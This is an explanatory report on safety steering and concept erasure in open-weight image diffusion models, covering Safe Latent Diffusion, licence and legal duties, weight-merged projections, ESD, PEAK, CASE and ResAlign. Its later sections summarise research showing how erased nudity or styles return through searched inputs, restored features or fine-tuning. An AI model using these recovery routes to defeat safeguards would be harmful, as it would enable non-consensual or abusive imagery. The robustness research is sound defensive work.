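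With the strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion, the average fell to 9.25% and the figure for Japan to 12%. Countries with high rates before steering still tended to have high rates afterwards (the rank correlation was 0.52), so the method reduced the bias without removing it. The team chose an ambiguous phrase to expose the bias, so 35% does not estimate how often everyday prompts produce unrequested nudity, but someone who typed that phrase could still get nudity they had not asked for.

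Filtering the training data didn't make steering redundant. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered data, but its associations between countries and nudity were still more frequent than those in version 1.4 with steering.

People who want steering also seem to give up little in quality. In a user study, participants judged the steered image at least as good as the unsteered one in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the preset. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for steering, but the figure includes ties, so it suggests only that participants usually saw no loss.

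The protection is uneven, though. The researchers estimated that if a user tried 25 of the I2P prompts and generated ten images for each, 96% of the images from the worst prompt would be flagged without steering, and 60% with the maximum preset. False alarms can explain part of that 60%, but if they made up all of the 9% of images that the classifiers still flag under that preset, and fell at random, the worst of 25 prompts would reach only about 30%. Either steering works less well on some prompts or false alarms are more common for certain kinds of picture. Schramowski and colleagues recommend also running the output filter for sensitive uses, such as a service for children.

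A willing user may also want to choose how much to suppress. The weak preset removes superficial blood splatter and may reduce nudity in clearly pornographic images, but it can leave a nude in an oil painting unchanged. That might suit an adult artist but would not suit a parent setting up the software for a child. In pictures of nudes, the medium preset tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger presets something closer to a dress.

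Companies that host someone else's checkpoint can also benefit from a safe default. The hosting company Replicate lists a version of Schramowski and colleagues' pipeline. Replicate says it changes the picture so that it no longer triggers the filter, which on its own would return a black square. This helps a host with no interest in unsafe pictures, because a customer loses the whole image when a filter raises a false alarm, while unnecessary steering usually changes the image only slightly. People are more likely to leave a safeguard on if it rarely gets in their way.

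Some hosts have no strong view either way and may decide based on cost. Safe Latent Diffusion runs the network one extra time at each step, which makes it about 50% more expensive than ordinary guidance for a host that pays for computing time by the second.

The value of a safe default therefore depends on the harm. Unexpected nudity or gore mainly affects the user, who can prevent it by leaving steering on. Sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child abuse imagery, harm someone other than the user, and the user is trying to make them. Such users can turn steering off, so a safe default does almost nothing to stop them, however well it performs on I2P.

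Defaults also need maintenance, which Safe Latent Diffusion no longer gets in Diffusers. It was never strictly a default there, since users had to select a separate pipeline. By May 2026, Hugging Face had deprecated that pipeline. People can still use it, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes to it, and advises anyone who has problems to reinstall the last version of the library that supported it. The pipeline also requires Stable Diffusion's text encoder and convolutional network, so it doesn't work with FLUX models. Someone who wants steering on a current model has to look elsewhere, for example to the code researchers publish with their papers.

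### What a licence can require

A developer can't force other people's software to run a safeguard, but it can make safeguards a condition of using the weights, as Black Forest Labs does in its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* for FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. Anyone who downloads or uses the model agrees to the terms. The permitted uses include private entertainment and hobby projects, so on paper the licence binds a person at home as much as a research laboratory.

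Like the FLUX.2 [dev] licence, it lets users choose either to apply filters, here against unlawful or infringing content, or to review images before distributing or displaying them. In February 2026, Black Forest Labs wrote that its licences require filters during generation, leaving out the option of review. A private user who chooses review and never shares a picture seems to have almost nothing to do, although the clause also covers "non-public" display, which a strict reader might apply to the user's own screen.

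The clause doesn't require steering, since a filter on the prompt or the finished image is enough. The clause also covers only unlawful or infringing content, so users have no duty under it to suppress lawful nudity or gore.

Two other terms apply whether or not the user shares anything. One forbids using the model to generate unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The other forbids circumventing or removing any protection that the company uses in connection with the model. It is unclear how far this second term extends, but not running the company's filters is presumably no breach, because the licence lets people use their own filters or rely on review.

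A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the model. But the file still works, and the company has to learn of the breach before it can act. The company says it sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models, and that it may ban users and developers it catches violating its policies. It is unlikely to notice someone who generates images on a laptop and shows them to nobody.

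Commercial hosts are easier to hold to their promises. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) apply to customers established in the European Union that build FLUX [dev] models into their own products. These customers have the same choice between filters and review, but the company may require reasonable filtering controls that it provides or endorses. They must also supply usage data, such as the number of images generated, and delete a model if the company tells them to. If "content filtering" can be read to include steering, the company could use the filtering clause to make a host run it.

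The terms also differ from model to model. Black Forest Labs released the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] 4B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence without rules about what people may generate. The company's help page *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) describes the model as fully open with no restrictions. The model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the misuses but adds that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence.

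Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) is meant to cover FLUX models used inside and outside the company's services. However, it supplements terms of service that someone who only downloads the 4B weights may never have accepted, so it is doubtful whether it binds them. The main technical protection against misuse by such a person is whatever the company trained into the weights.

FLUX 3 Image Klein has a different licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, and the clauses above don't automatically apply to it. According to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX* (2026), Black Forest Labs filtered the training data, added safety training and had an outside firm, Cinder, evaluate both versions. Developers remain responsible for how they deploy the model.

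### What the law forbids

Criminal law applies regardless of the licence terms. In the EU and the UK, the main offences concern the images themselves and what people do with them. They don't require a private person to keep a filter or steering method switched on.

| Law | What it covers | Whom it binds | Does it reach an image kept private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of Children Act 1978 (England and Wales) | Making or sharing indecent photographs of children, including computer-made images that look like photographs | Anyone | Yes |
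| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (England and Wales) | Creating, or asking someone to create, a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent | Anyone | Yes |
| EU Directive 2011/93 on child sexual abuse | Producing, possessing or sharing child abuse material, including realistic artificial images | Member states, which must make it a crime | Depends on the country |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women | Making sexual deepfakes without consent and then publishing them | Member states, which have until June 2027 to make it a crime | No |
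| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosing that a deepfake is artificial | Providers and professional users | No |

The English offences extend furthest into private life. Making a realistic sexual image of a child at home is an offence even if nobody else ever sees it. Since the 2025 act, so is making a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent. An older offence, in force since January 2024, covers sharing such images, including deepfakes.

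EU law is more permissive. The 2011 directive lets member states exempt realistic artificial child abuse images that someone produces and keeps solely for private use, provided that no other child abuse material was used to produce them and there is no risk of their spreading. The 2024 directive covers a sexual deepfake only if someone makes it accessible to the public and doing so is likely to cause serious harm. National laws can be stricter than either directive, so what is legal for a private user may differ between Germany and Ireland. The AI Act's duties for users do not apply to people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

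Lawmakers have also targeted the generators themselves. In the UK, the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed to criminalise making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child abuse imagery. In March 2026, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament each backed a ban under the AI Act on systems that generate such imagery or non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Both texts could still change at those dates, so a host or distributor needs to check the versions now in force.

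Rules about tools can give hosts a direct reason to keep safeguards running, because a host supplies a working system to other people. These rules have less effect on a private user with a general-purpose checkpoint. The British proposal covered possession, so it could apply to someone at home, but only if the generator had been made or adapted for child abuse imagery. An ordinary image model running without steering would not meet that description.

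## Can steering be written into the weights before release?

A developer who wants steering to stay with a downloaded checkpoint has to build it into the weights. For some methods, the developer can multiply the steering operation into a matrix the network already uses, without any training. For others, the developer can train a copy of the model until its predictions without steering resemble the original's predictions with steering. Either way, the edited checkpoint runs in standard software and takes no extra time per image.

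### Merging a projection into a layer

With a steering vector s of length 1 and strength β, unclipped CASteer turns a cross-attention output c into

c_new = (I − β ssᵀ) c

Gaintseva and colleagues point out that in SDXL and SANA, a cross-attention layer ends by multiplying its values by a plain matrix W. If h stands for those values, then c = Wh and

c_new = (I − β ssᵀ) W h

Neither W nor I − β ssᵀ depends on the image, so the developer can compute (I − β ssᵀ)W once and store it in place of W. The product has the same size as W. If a layer also adds a constant vector at the end, the developer can multiply that vector by I − β ssᵀ as well.

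Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the concept's direction is s = (1, 0). For h = (1, 1), the unedited layer returns (3, 4).

| Strength β | First row of the merged matrix | Second row | Output for h = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| 1.5 | (−1, −0.5) | (1, 3) | (−1.5, 4) |
| 2 | (−2, −1) | (1, 3) | (−3, 4) |

The merge multiplies the first row by 1 − β, where β is the steering strength. Only a β of exactly 1 sets the row to zero and deletes what it held. A β of 2 flips the sign of every number in the row, which changes how the layer behaves without deleting anything.

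A real steering vector rarely lines up with one row. With s = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1, the merged matrix has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). Neither row is zero, but every output is now a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to s. The layer can no longer produce output in the concept's direction, although other parts of the network still can.

Gaintseva and colleagues give the merging formula as (I − ssᵀ)W, which is strength 1, but their main experiments use strength 2. A developer who follows the formula would therefore get a much weaker safeguard than the main results suggest. On the I2P prompts, without clipping, SDXL produced 282 detections of exposed body parts with no steering, 86 at strength 1 and 27 at strength 2. They ran the steering as separate code, but a merged layer does the same arithmetic, so the counts should carry over apart from rounding. The stronger setting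 deletes nothing, because it reverses the component along s instead of removing it.

Raising the strength further can push some patches towards the concept. A patch whose component in the concept's direction is −1 ends up at β − 1, which is 1 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 4. On SANA, detections fell from 91 to 9 at strength 2, then rose to 21 at strength 4. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect that patches pushed towards nudity in this way caused the rise, since the clipped version stayed at 2 detections.

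One matrix can remove several concepts if the developer first makes their steering vectors perpendicular to one another. For two such vectors, the combined matrix is I − β(s₁s₁ᵀ + s₂s₂ᵀ). Removing Snoopy and nudity together from Stable Diffusion 1.4 left 14 nudity detections, compared with 12 when only nudity was removed, but it changed unrelated pictures more. The FID between steered and unsteered pictures of legislators was 99.9, compared with 40.9 when only Snoopy was removed.

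The developer has to edit many layers, since steering a single layer of SDXL had a negligible effect. The last 36 cross-attention layers were enough to remove a style, though. When only those were steered, GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in none of the test pictures, and pictures in other artists' styles changed less than with full steering. Snoopy was harder to remove this way, probably because a character's shape depends on earlier layers.

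### What a fixed matrix can't hold

Clipping can't be merged into the weights, because a matrix always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. With s = (1, 0) and β = 2, clipped CASteer turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4) but leaves (−3, −4) unchanged. A matrix that turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4) has to turn (−3, −4) into (3, −4). Removing clipping made little difference on SDXL, where 26 detections remained with it and 27 without it.

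Steering vectors that change from step to step are a separate obstacle. The network uses the same W throughout sampling, so W can hold only one vector per layer. A developer could store a different W for each step, but the pipeline would then need code to switch between them, which brings back the original problem. (Vectors that differ between layers are fine, because each layer has its own matrix.)

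For SDXL and SANA, Gaintseva and colleagues avoid the problem by taking their vectors from distilled versions of the models, which can produce an image in one step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no such version, so they used the vectors from its first sampling step for the whole run. Without clipping, this left 27 nudity detections, compared with 7 for the full method and 646 for the unsteered model. Meeting both conditions for merging therefore left roughly four times as many detections as the full method, but still removed about 96% of the unsteered model's detections.

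Methods that respond to the prompt can't be merged either. SAFREE builds part of its projection from the prompt, so its matrices differ between requests. *SHIFT* (2026), a steering method for FLUX.1 models, uses separate directions for different tokens and a gate that depends on the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion calculates at each step which numbers in the grid to correct.

Some of the best recent steering relies on these features. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *RASteer* that CASteer's direction for one concept often overlaps with concepts that should stay. For example, steering against the game character Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. Their method collects directions for the concepts to keep and removes part of the overlap from the steering direction. If the overlap is o, on a scale from 0 to 1, it removes a share 1 − o of the overlap. Removing all of it could leave too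 little of the direction to suppress the target.

The corrected direction changes between sampling steps because the overlap does, and the method also uses clipping. A fixed matrix can't reproduce either feature. In a common test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the unsteered model had 612 detections, compared with 13 with RASteer, 24 with CASteer and 83 with the best weight edit in the comparison. A developer who used only steering that can be merged into the weights algebraically would lose some of steering's advantage over weight edits.

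### Projecting out more than one direction

A fixed matrix can cover the range of forms a concept takes, instead of following the concept from step to step. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, do this with CASE. They run a few prompts that describe the concept, using ten starting noises and ten sampling steps for each, and record the cross-attention outputs at every step. For each layer, they then find the directions that account for 95% of the variation in those outputs. They do the same for concepts the model should keep.

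Let P_F be the matrix that projects onto the directions to forget, and P_R the one for the directions to retain. The edit is

E = I − P_F (I − P_R)

CASE multiplies E into the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer. The key matrix affects how much attention a word gets, and the value matrix affects what the word contributes to the picture. E leaves a vector unchanged if it lies wholly within the retained directions, because I − P_R maps that vector to zero.

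This protection means that the forgotten directions are only partly removed when they overlap with the retained ones. If the direction to forget is (0.6, 0.8) and the one to retain is (1, 0), E shrinks the forgotten direction to (0.216, 0.288), 36% of its original length. Removing the remaining 36% would damage the retained concept.

Moon and colleagues tested whether recorded activations describe a concept better than text embeddings. They built one set of directions from each, using the same six prompts, and trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in differently worded prompts. The classifier using activations detected about five times as many of these prompts.

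On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CASE reduced the share of test images with detected nudity from 37.7% to 1.6%, compared with 5.7% for SAFREE and 15.2% for Erased Stable Diffusion, the trained edit by Gandikota and colleagues. But CASE also lowered the score for preserving nearby concepts from 0.609 to 0.402, while SAFREE lowered it only to 0.491. CASE's drop is unsurprising because Moon and colleagues specified no concepts to retain for nudity, which reduces E to I − P_F. For artists' styles, they did specify concepts to retain. CASE then reduced the share of images with the unwanted style from 65.5% to 20.7%, and the preservation score fell only from 0.636 to 0.601.

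### Training a copy to imitate guidance

Training can handle cases that algebra can't, because a network can learn to respond differently to different inputs. Erased Stable Diffusion starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen and acts as a teacher, while the other learns this noise prediction for the unwanted concept c:

ε_new(z, c) ← ε_old(z, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]

The training target reverses classifier-free guidance by subtracting the concept's effect instead of adding it, and η sets the strength. If the teacher returns (0, 0) without a prompt and (0.2, 0.8) for the concept, the target is (−0.2, −0.8) at η = 1 and (−0.6, −2.4) at η = 3. Training reduces the squared error between the new model's prediction and this target.

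Gandikota and colleagues derive the rule from a change in how likely the model is to produce each image x:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here P_old(c | x) is the old model's probability that picture x shows the concept c. If that probability is twice as high for one picture as for another, the edit halves the first picture's likelihood relative to the second at η = 1 and cuts it to an eighth at η = 3.

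The method needs only a short text such as "nudity", with no pictures. In each round, the learning copy partly denoises an image of the concept. The teacher then makes two predictions for that image, one with the text and one without, and the training code combines them into the target and adjusts the copy's weights. After 1,000 rounds, the developer can discard the teacher and release the copy.

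The effect depends on which weights the training is allowed to change. Gandikota and colleagues' ESD-x edits the cross-attention layers. The prompt enters through these layers, so the edit works mainly when the prompt mentions the concept. ESD-u edits all the other layers of the denoising network and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

ESD-x, the narrower edit, is better for removing an artist's style. ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from other artists' pictures, while ESD-x mostly left those alone. In a study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by a given artist. Pictures from the unedited model averaged 3.21. After removal of that artist's style, the average was 1.12 with ESD-x and 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion. After removal of a different artist's style, it was 2.92 with ESD-x and 2.50 with Safe Latent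 Diffusion, so ESD-x also did less damage to other styles.

ESD-x can partly remove a concept even when a prompt words it differently from the training text. Gandikota and colleagues trained five versions to remove descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The tower appeared in an average of 38 of 100 images, down from 79.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-u for nudity, since many I2P prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. Wu and colleagues reran both ESD-u and ESD-x and also found that ESD-u worked better. It reduced nudity detections from 612 to 113, while ESD-x reduced them only to 274.

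Removing whole classes of object was less precise. Across ten classes, a classifier's accuracy on the removed class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, to 63.2%. Churches were particularly hard to remove. The edited model tended to leave out the crosses but still draw the building, and the classifier recognised 54.2% of the results as churches.

### Training sparse features out of the model

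Erased Stable Diffusion trains the copy to match a target final prediction, but doesn't specify which internal features to change. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to specify those features. *CRISP* (2025) earlier introduced a similar method for language models, which trains them to suppress selected features in unwanted contexts and keep their original activations elsewhere.

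PEAK trains its autoencoder on the outputs of one cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To find the features for nudity, Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they mention nudity. They scored each feature by multiplying its average activation by the share of sampling steps in which it ranked among the most active. They used seven features that scored high on the nudity prompts but not on the paired prompts without nudity.

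They then train a copy of the image model with two goals:

L = L_erase + λ · L_pres

L_erase is the average squared activation of the selected features, so reducing it pushes them towards zero. L_pres is the average squared difference between the copy and the original on the other features, which discourages unrelated changes. The weight λ is 0.02. For each example, the original model runs one to eight sampling steps from random noise, and both models then process the same unfinished image. Training takes 100 steps and changes only the cross-attention weights. The finished checkpoint doesn't need the autoencoder.

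PEAK reduced nudity detections on I2P from 582 to 6, while Erased Stable Diffusion left 70. STEREO, another trained edit, also left 6 but changed ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 54.2 on 1,000 COCO captions against PEAK's 41.6. PEAK's CLIP score was 26.46, close to the unedited model's 26.63. Prompts designed to bring the nudity back succeeded 5.6% of the time on average after the PEAK edit, down from 96.5%.

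The I2P count may make the method look slightly better than it is, because Jiang and colleagues included I2P prompts in the autoencoder's training data. They describe these prompts as a separate split, but also say the test set has all 4,703 prompts. The method worked on other concepts too. A classifier recognised Snoopy in none of the edited model's pictures of him, and its accuracy on other characters stayed at about 95%. Recognition of Van Gogh's style fell from 95% to 13.7%, while accuracy on other styles did not fall.

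The preservation term was essential. Without it (λ = 0), the model produced no detected nudity, but FID rose to 184.9 and the CLIP score dropped to 16.64, so the pictures had largely stopped matching their prompts. The choice of features also mattered, since training the model to suppress seven random features left 619 detections, slightly more than the unedited model produced.

Jiang and colleagues also tried setting nudity features to zero during sampling, without training the image model. Suppressing six features reduced detections of armpits, bellies and breasts from 530 to 7, compared with 1 for the trained checkpoint. Writing the suppression into the weights didn't weaken it, at least on this test.

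One result in PEAK conflicts with Gandikota and colleagues' advice on nudity. Editing cross-attention left 6 detections, compared with 18 after editing the other layers. This is probably because PEAK measures its features at the output of a cross-attention block, so the weights there control them most directly. The best layers to edit seem to depend on the training goal as well as the concept.

### Fixing the strength at release

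Someone who runs steering as code can change its strength for each image, but a developer who edits the weights has to choose one strength for everybody. To measure the effect of this choice, Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with ESD-u at three strengths and tested each model on pictures of ordinary objects.

| Strength η | Nudity erased | Reduction in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
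| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 3 to 10 erases another 4% of the nudity but more than doubles the loss of object accuracy. Strong settings also affect subjects that the developer didn't name. On I2P's violence prompts, classifiers flagged 43% of the original model's images, 37% after the nudity edit at η = 1 and 26% at η = 10. Some developers might welcome that, but a film studio that wanted a model without nudity might still need it to draw a battle.

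Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the right strength depends on the application. A developer who publishes a checkpoint has to choose a strength without knowing the application. Publishing several versions helps only a little, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Covering three concepts, each left unedited or removed at one of three strengths, would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 checkpoints. With Erased Stable Diffusion or PEAK, each new setting also requires another training run.

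Merged projections are easier to adjust, since the change to each matrix is β times a fixed matrix, s(sᵀW). The developer could publish that change separately and let users choose β. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and outputs, storing the change takes 2,560 numbers, compared with about 1.6 million for W. But users could then set β to zero or never download the extra file, so the safeguard would be optional again.

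Wu and colleagues note that weight edits are also difficult to switch or undo, and that repeated edits can interfere with one another and make it harder to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. A developer who receives removal requests one at a time can limit the effects of repeated editing by redoing all the edits together from the original checkpoint, but then has to publish a new file each time.

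A weight edit is also harder for users to inspect. Unlike the Safe Latent Diffusion pipeline, an edited checkpoint contains no readable safety concept, so users depend on the developer to tell them what it suppresses and how strongly.

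## Do edited weights protect a released model better?

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent their weight edit, Erased Stable Diffusion, even with access to the weights. Their main evidence on nudity is a count of the images with exposed body parts that each model produced from the I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 before the edit and 134 after it, at the weakest of the three strengths they tried. Version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417.

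Some of those 134 may be false alarms. When the team checked NudeNet's detections of male genitalia by hand, they found none left after the edit, whereas version 2.0 removed only 60%.

Unlike steering, the edit remains in place when the pipeline changes, and it was far cheaper than retraining. Users reported that version 2.0 made worse pictures, but retraining is so expensive that it is hard to trace such effects to a particular change in the data. *eval-unlearn* (2026) describes retraining on curated data as expensive and often ineffective.

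However, the I2P counts use only one image per prompt, and the people who wrote the prompts weren't trying to get past an edit. An edited model could also omit the erased concept with the starting noises its developers checked, then produce it from the same prompt with a different noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) examined 4,000 images from edited models and found the erased concept in nearly 1,000 of them. The paper attributes these failures to the small number of training updates in an edit, which cover too few starting noises. It proposes training more often on the noises most likely to produce the concept.

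### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit can work. Guidance-based avoidance changes how the model responds to a prompt, so it produces a different picture but could still make the unwanted one. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to produce the unwanted picture, whatever the input. The results can look identical, because after either kind of edit to remove dogs, the model responds to "image of a dog" with some other coherent picture.

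To tell the two apart, they tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. Two of the edits, ESD-x and ESD-u, are versions of Erased Stable Diffusion. UCE uses a formula to change the cross-attention weights, and RECE repeats that kind of edit to catch descriptions that still produce the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to get better at generating it, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

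One test searched for an input that would make the edited model produce the erased concept. Another used the original model for the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model for the rest. A third made the sampling more random. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, how often it recognised other concepts that the model should still draw.

| Edit | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finished picture | More random sampling | Other concepts |
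|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven edits look successful with an ordinary prompt, but ESD-x and ESD-u do much worse on the other tests. ESD, the edit behind the 2023 claim, therefore seems mostly to steer the model away from a concept. This fits its training, in which a copy of the model learns to imitate guidance away from the concept.

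The picture-finishing test is harder to interpret because the original model generates part of each image, and after 10 steps the broad composition may already be in place. When the original model ran for only 5 steps, the share of images in which STEREO produced the concept fell from 21.2% to 3.2%, so most of its apparent failure probably came from what the original model had already generated. UCE still produced the concept in 42.7% of images.

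An edit can also pass one test and fail another. The task-vector edit resisted the search for inputs, but when Lu and colleagues hid part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the edited model filled in the missing part recognisably.

They also tracked what replaced the concept as each edit grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily towards one nearby concept. With both versions of Erased Stable Diffusion, they became more varied, like the pictures the model makes with no prompt. We would expect this if gradient ascent and task vectors damage the model's knowledge of the concept, while Erased Stable Diffusion makes the prompt less effective at guiding the model towards it.

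The most resistant edits did the most damage to other concepts. The classifier recognised other concepts in 75% of UCE's images but in only about 52% of those from gradient ascent and STEREO. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, show a similar problem with nudity. After editing with STEREO, AdvUnlearn or AGE, the model failed to draw a person when the prompt was "A person". Their method collects harmless words that tend to accompany the unwanted concept and protects them during training. Few developers would release a general-purpose model that couldn't draw people, so they may have to accept a less thorough edit.

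### What the November 2026 audit found

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked for features that responded more weakly to a concept after the model was edited. They then restored those features' original responses in the edited model, without changing its weights or the prompt, and checked whether the concept returned.

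They planned to test 13 concepts with six edits, or 78 combinations. In about a fifth of the individual trials, the edited model still drew the concept when asked for it, so there was nothing to recover. Excluding these trials and applying other checks left 67 combinations with enough usable images. The concept returned in 40 of these, meaning it appeared clearly more often than with random features, by at least 20 percentage points.

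Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles and copyrighted subjects returned in only 14 of 39. After ESD-u, the version Gandikota and colleagues recommend for removing nudity, the detector found nudity in 48% of the test images, compared with none when the team supplied random features.

The total of 40 is somewhat generous because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and counted a combination as a success if either worked on the same test scenes. Separately, the two methods succeeded in 22 and 37 combinations. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images of cats with a UCE-edited model, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with 0 of 48 for random features. The difference is real but smaller than their own 20-point margin. A small trial on a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, found 11 of 48 compared with 8 of 48, which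 is weak evidence either way. The detectors also counted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

The audit can't measure how much of a concept an edited model retains, because the added features carry information from the original model. These features could sometimes produce the concept even when the prompt didn't include it. The edited model can at least still turn the original model's internal description of a bicycle or a nude into a picture. Shi and colleagues leave open how much of that description the edited model also keeps. The procedure poses little practical threat in itself, since anyone who can carry it out already has the unedited model.

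*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that researchers have recovered erased concepts from edited models, including models edited with leading methods. Editing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept stays erased, although it can still make misuse harder.

### Surviving later fine-tuning

People who download open weights often fine-tune them on their own pictures, for example to teach the model a new style. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that this could bring erased concepts back in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, even when the new pictures seemed unrelated to those concepts. A user who wanted a safe model could therefore undo the edit by accident.

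In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. They fine-tuned each edited model for 200 steps on harmless pictures from either DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet detected sexual content, averaged over three runs. ResAlign is their own method.

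| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 36.0% | not given | not given |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn started well ahead of Erased Stable Diffusion but ended behind it after DiffusionDB. A developer who compared them only at release would have picked the one that held up worse.

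ResAlign rehearses fine-tuning while it edits the model. It looks for weights θ that minimise

L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

θ_FT stands for the same weights after simulated fine-tuning. L_harm falls as the model gets worse at reproducing a set of unsafe pictures, and R measures how far its predictions for harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The bracketed term measures the harm that fine-tuning brings back. Suppose one edit gives an L_harm of −5, which fine-tuning raises to −2, and another gives −4, which rises to −3.5. With β = 1 and equal values of R, the totals are −2 and −3.5, so the method selects the second edit even though it looks weaker at release.

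Working backwards through every simulated training step would take too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat the fine-tuned weights θ′ as minimising the fine-tuning error plus a penalty, ‖θ′ − θ‖²/2γ, for moving away from the starting weights θ. They can then use the final weights alone to estimate how a change to θ affects the result.

They also vary the pictures, learning rate, number of steps and training method between rehearsals, and most of the benefit comes from this variety. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, the rate was 22.7% with no rehearsal and 18.3% when every rehearsal was the same. Varying the pictures cut it to 3.2%, and varying the other settings as well cut it to 1.9%.

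The paper's explanation is that ResAlign finds a flatter region of L_harm. For small random changes to the weights, the expected rise in L_harm is about (σ²/2d) · Tr(H), where σ is the size of the change, d is the number of weights and Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in every direction. A small change therefore brings back little harm where the curvature is low. This approximation may fail under heavy fine-tuning.

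One drawback of ResAlign is that it tends to return distorted, mosaic-like images for unsafe prompts. When the team used the gentler training target from Erased Stable Diffusion to avoid this, the rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 11.8% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. Some of the rehearsal prompts also came from DiffusionDB, though the team checked that none overlapped with the test. The standard version also worked on the larger SDXL, where the rate rose from 3.3% to 5.9%.

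An earlier method, *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), is designed to make related harmless abilities break down if somebody retrains the unsafe one. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reached 11.3% after retraining on DreamBench++ and 15.2% after DiffusionDB, so ResAlign clearly improved on it. They still think perfect resistance to harmful training data may be impossible, because someone can teach the missing concept as if it were new, and these models learn new concepts from few pictures.

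*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.5 after harmless fine-tuning, and its ranking nearly reverses that of Lu and colleagues. RECE and UCE kept their safety best, although they did badly when Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that defeat the edits. STEREO resisted that search but was among the worst after fine-tuning, along with AdvUnlearn. A developer therefore has to choose between protection from determined users and protection from accidental damage from fine-tuning, or test for both.

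The ranking is more informative than the robustness scores behind it. The printed formula gives 0.5 to a model whose safety doesn't change, and more only if the model becomes safer. It can't produce the 1.000 reported for SalUn after light fine-tuning, because that edit was almost perfectly safe to begin with.

Alam and colleagues also found that image quality, measured by FID, improved after fine-tuning for all eleven edits. Someone who checked only the images they wanted to generate would see a better model and might not notice that it had become less safe. Fine-tuning with non-English captions damaged several edits, including Erased Stable Diffusion, more than fine-tuning with ordinary English captions did.

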